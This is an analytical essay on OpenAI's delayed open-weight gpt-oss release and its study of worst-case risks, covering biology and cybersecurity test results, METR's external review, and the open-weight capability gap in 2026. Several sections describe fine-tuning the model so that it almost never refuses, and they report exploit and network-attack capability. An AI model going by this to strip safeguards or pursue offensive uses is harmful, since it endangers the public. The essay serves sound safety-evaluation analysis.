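OpenAI postponed the model twice, and only the second time for safety. It had planned to release it before the end of June. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that Altman first delayed the release until later in the summer because the research team had made "unexpected and quite amazing" progress that needed more time. He promised that the result would be "very worth the wait", but did not say what it was.

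On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week, and gave no new date. He said OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", but did not name the areas. He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal" but said the company's standards for an open release were high. He wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

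Sceptics attributed the delay to competing models. On the day OpenAI announced it, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights and impressive coding skills. On Hacker News, a user called krackers guessed that OpenAI's model had done worse than K2, and argued that no serious engineer would cite safety when users could undo the safety training. Another user, adidoit, wondered whether the timing was a coincidence, reasoning that OpenAI could not settle for a "middle-of-the-pack" model. Others blamed Grok 4, a new closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the *South China Morning Post* article *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips took the delay as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep pace with Chinese open models.

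Gizmodo found no confirmation from OpenAI that K2 was the cause. It quoted the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin, who had heard that OpenAI's model was much smaller than K2 but "super powerful", and that the company had discovered "a big issue just before release". He would not say what the issue was, but called the reason "frankly absurd". He was right about the size, but the rest is an anonymous rumour, and the "big issue" could have been a safety problem or an ordinary technical fault.

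The case for K2 rests almost entirely on the date. OpenAI would have had to assess K2 and cancel its own launch within a day, unless it knew in advance how good K2 would be. OpenAI did have time to retrain its own model afterwards, but no evidence has emerged that it did. It released gpt-oss 25 days later, and training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which about 3,500 chips could complete in 25 days.

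There is better evidence that the safety tests were real. In the model card, OpenAI says that it first compared gpt-oss-120b's biological abilities mainly with those of an updated DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the process. OpenAI was therefore still doing biology tests after K2's release, which fits Altman's explanation. This doesn't establish that safety was his only reason for the delay, or that OpenAI had found anything alarming.

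K2 did affect the release in a way the sceptics had not suggested. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly extend what open models could do in biology, because K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking had already advanced far enough. If OpenAI had launched the model in mid-July as planned, it would have had mainly the updated R1 for comparison, and it might have had to conclude that gpt-oss-120b would significantly extend those capabilities.

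## Whether the tests before gpt-oss kept the promise

The main evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise is a study it published with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how dangerous somebody could make the model if they worked hard at it. All five researchers were at OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but that rate describes only the released version, which an attacker can change.

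### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues called their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss-120b until it almost never refused, and found that its other abilities were about the same as before. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using specialised training material and tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

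The study assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few people fit that description, and fewer still have OpenAI's own training methods, which the study used, so its results probably overstate what most attackers could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method for OpenAI and pointed out a route that the study leaves out. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

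The Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this category out because gpt-oss was far below the High level, and they doubted that a little more training would change that. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on software engineering and research problems. It ran its usual self-improvement tests without trying to strengthen the model first, and gpt-oss scored below o3 and o4-mini.

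The study mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was below High too. This reasoning leaves little room for error in biology, where METR described o3 as close to the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area. To estimate marginal risk, the study also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and an updated DeepSeek R1.

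### Results in biology

The table shows how the altered gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four internal biology tests. Some of the comparisons with human experts come from the model card.

| Test | Against o3 | Against unaltered open models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, which people mostly pick up by working in a field | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 | Below their consensus |
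| ProtocolQA, on errors in published lab procedures | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below | Clearly above all three | Below |

The model card differs on the first row. OpenAI ranks o3 highest on tacit knowledge there too, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, which may explain the difference. The margin of error on some of these tests is several points, so a one-point difference in either direction means little.

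Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. On the long-form questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A developer who had tested only the released model would have missed this ability. But the altered model couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in lab procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it for that task.

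SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also probed the model by hand and gave it longer tasks. According to the model card, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall, with less depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself.

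The study also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. It had not reduced them for o4-mini, which is about as good as gpt-oss on general tests. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. The researchers suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by adding more biology data. But they also listed restoring the filtered documents as something that might make gpt-oss more dangerous, and they did not try it.

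### Results in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning had much less effect here. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error and, according to the model card, scored three points below o3.

In a harder set of tests, models had to carry out a whole attack on one of five simulated networks. Every model scored zero without hints. The paper implies that some did better with hints, while the model card says no model solved any of the networks even with them. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but neither version suggests that any model was close to High.

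The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Browsing didn't help either, since the model didn't try to use the web in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for more ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and developers were already working hard to fix them for commercial reasons.

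An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, because OpenAI considered even its best models well below High. It therefore did not measure whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open-weight models people could already download.

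The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI needed that finding under its Framework, and the published results support it, though more strongly in cybersecurity than in biology.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Heidecke had said OpenAI would also test the model with outside experts. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

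METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had told it to suggest only additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Each suggestion had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The first results METR saw came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model before gpt-oss.

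The review still improved the tests. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' abilities, strengthened the simulated attack by training gpt-oss on more examples of faulty lab procedures, and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not available online.

In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted the model to make several attempts on every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
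- They wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it measured something the other tests missed.
- They wanted to know how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last reply is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the tests. Closed models rarely refuse the questions because most of the questions are harmless substitutes for the tasks OpenAI is worried about.

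METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it makes a "holistic" judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR's table credits OpenAI with eight of the 17 recommendations overall, while OpenAI reported nine, probably because it counted the partly completed one.

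The most serious gap in the evidence is that outsiders can't check what score on ProtocolQA, a biology test, would have stopped the release. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's rating might depend largely on this one.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. It says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it edited the passage about the missing criteria to remove a reference to how the published paper differed from the draft.

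A review of method is weaker evidence than an independent test, in which outsiders examine the model with their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the same distinction. The company had arranged independent tests for GPT-5, but argued that few organisations outside the big AI companies could do large-scale adversarial training, so reviewers were more useful for gpt-oss. That is a good reason for OpenAI to create the altered models itself, but outsiders could still test them afterwards, as SecureBio did in biology. The model card describes no equivalent test in cybersecurity, so OpenAI kept Heidecke's promise more fully in biology than in cybersecurity.

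### What the comparison with rivals can show

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could, then compared it with rivals that it had not fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. The error strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about how much gpt-oss added. An attacker could also fine-tune Kimi K2, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than the measured one. But the comparison is weak evidence of how close the most dangerous open-weight model already was to High, because that model might have been a fine-tuned K2.

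OpenAI's two documents also differ on how close the rivals came. In the paper, OpenAI compares unaltered models and says that another open model scored "at or near" gpt-oss on most biology tests. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI says that on most tests an unaltered rival "comes near to matching" the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. This claim is stronger, and the table above supports it only loosely, because a rival was about level on two tests, slightly behind on one and clearly behind on the other.

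Wallace and colleagues were franker than the card, whose introduction says only that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. They called their altered model generally the most capable of the open models and said its release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". The 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, has the same findings in its abstract. But the abstract's last sentence, which originally said that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, now says they led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" would be limited.

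### How small steps can add up

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High without any of them making a large jump. Suppose dangerous ability could be measured on a single scale, with High at 100 and the best open model at 80. If each new release adds 3 points, the sixth reaches 98 and the seventh 101. Even the developer of the seventh could truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than one already available.

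A fixed limit would stop the seventh release if the developer could measure accurately enough to tell 98 from 101. The developer would also have to measure what the model can do after an attacker has altered it. If fine-tuning adds 6 points, the fifth release, which scores 95 unaltered, is already over the limit.

OpenAI's decision withstands this objection because gpt-oss was found to be below High. The objection would apply to a developer that published a model only because similar ones existed.

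### How far open-weight models had come by late 2026

By the second half of 2026, people could download models far better at hacking than anything OpenAI had tested for gpt-oss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

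Later estimates are similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap in general ability seems smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

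In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's tests could complete an attack on a simulated network by itself. A year later, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed such an attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had succeeded in six or seven. OpenAI and AISI used different simulations, so the results aren't directly comparable, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. But open models have also succeeded against real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

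Open-weight models may already have passed OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in that area in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If Barry's estimate is right, the best open model in October was about as capable as the best closed models of March or April. AISI had already found that an earlier version of that model, GLM-5.2, matched leading closed models from February on short tasks but was further behind on long attacks. Neither Barry nor AISI used OpenAI's own tests, so the claim that open models have passed the threshold is an inference.

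The evidence in biology is thinner but supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in both areas, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI gave it. OpenAI had been treating some of its closed models as High in biology since July 2025.

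In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its new closed model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. If open models stayed six or seven months behind, an open model could be about as capable as Astra by the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also points out that a lag between release dates doesn't measure how soon attackers will adopt a new model.

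The change is mostly reassuring about gpt-oss itself. Much stronger models are free in late 2026, so an attacker has little reason to start with gpt-oss. Its marginal risk was small in August 2025 and has almost certainly fallen since.

The same change makes a test of marginal risk much easier to pass. OpenAI could now build an open model far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still find that it added little risk beyond that of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A fixed threshold would still rule out that model if it reached High, unless OpenAI invoked the Framework's marginal-risk clause. An open-weight release could hardly meet that clause's conditions.
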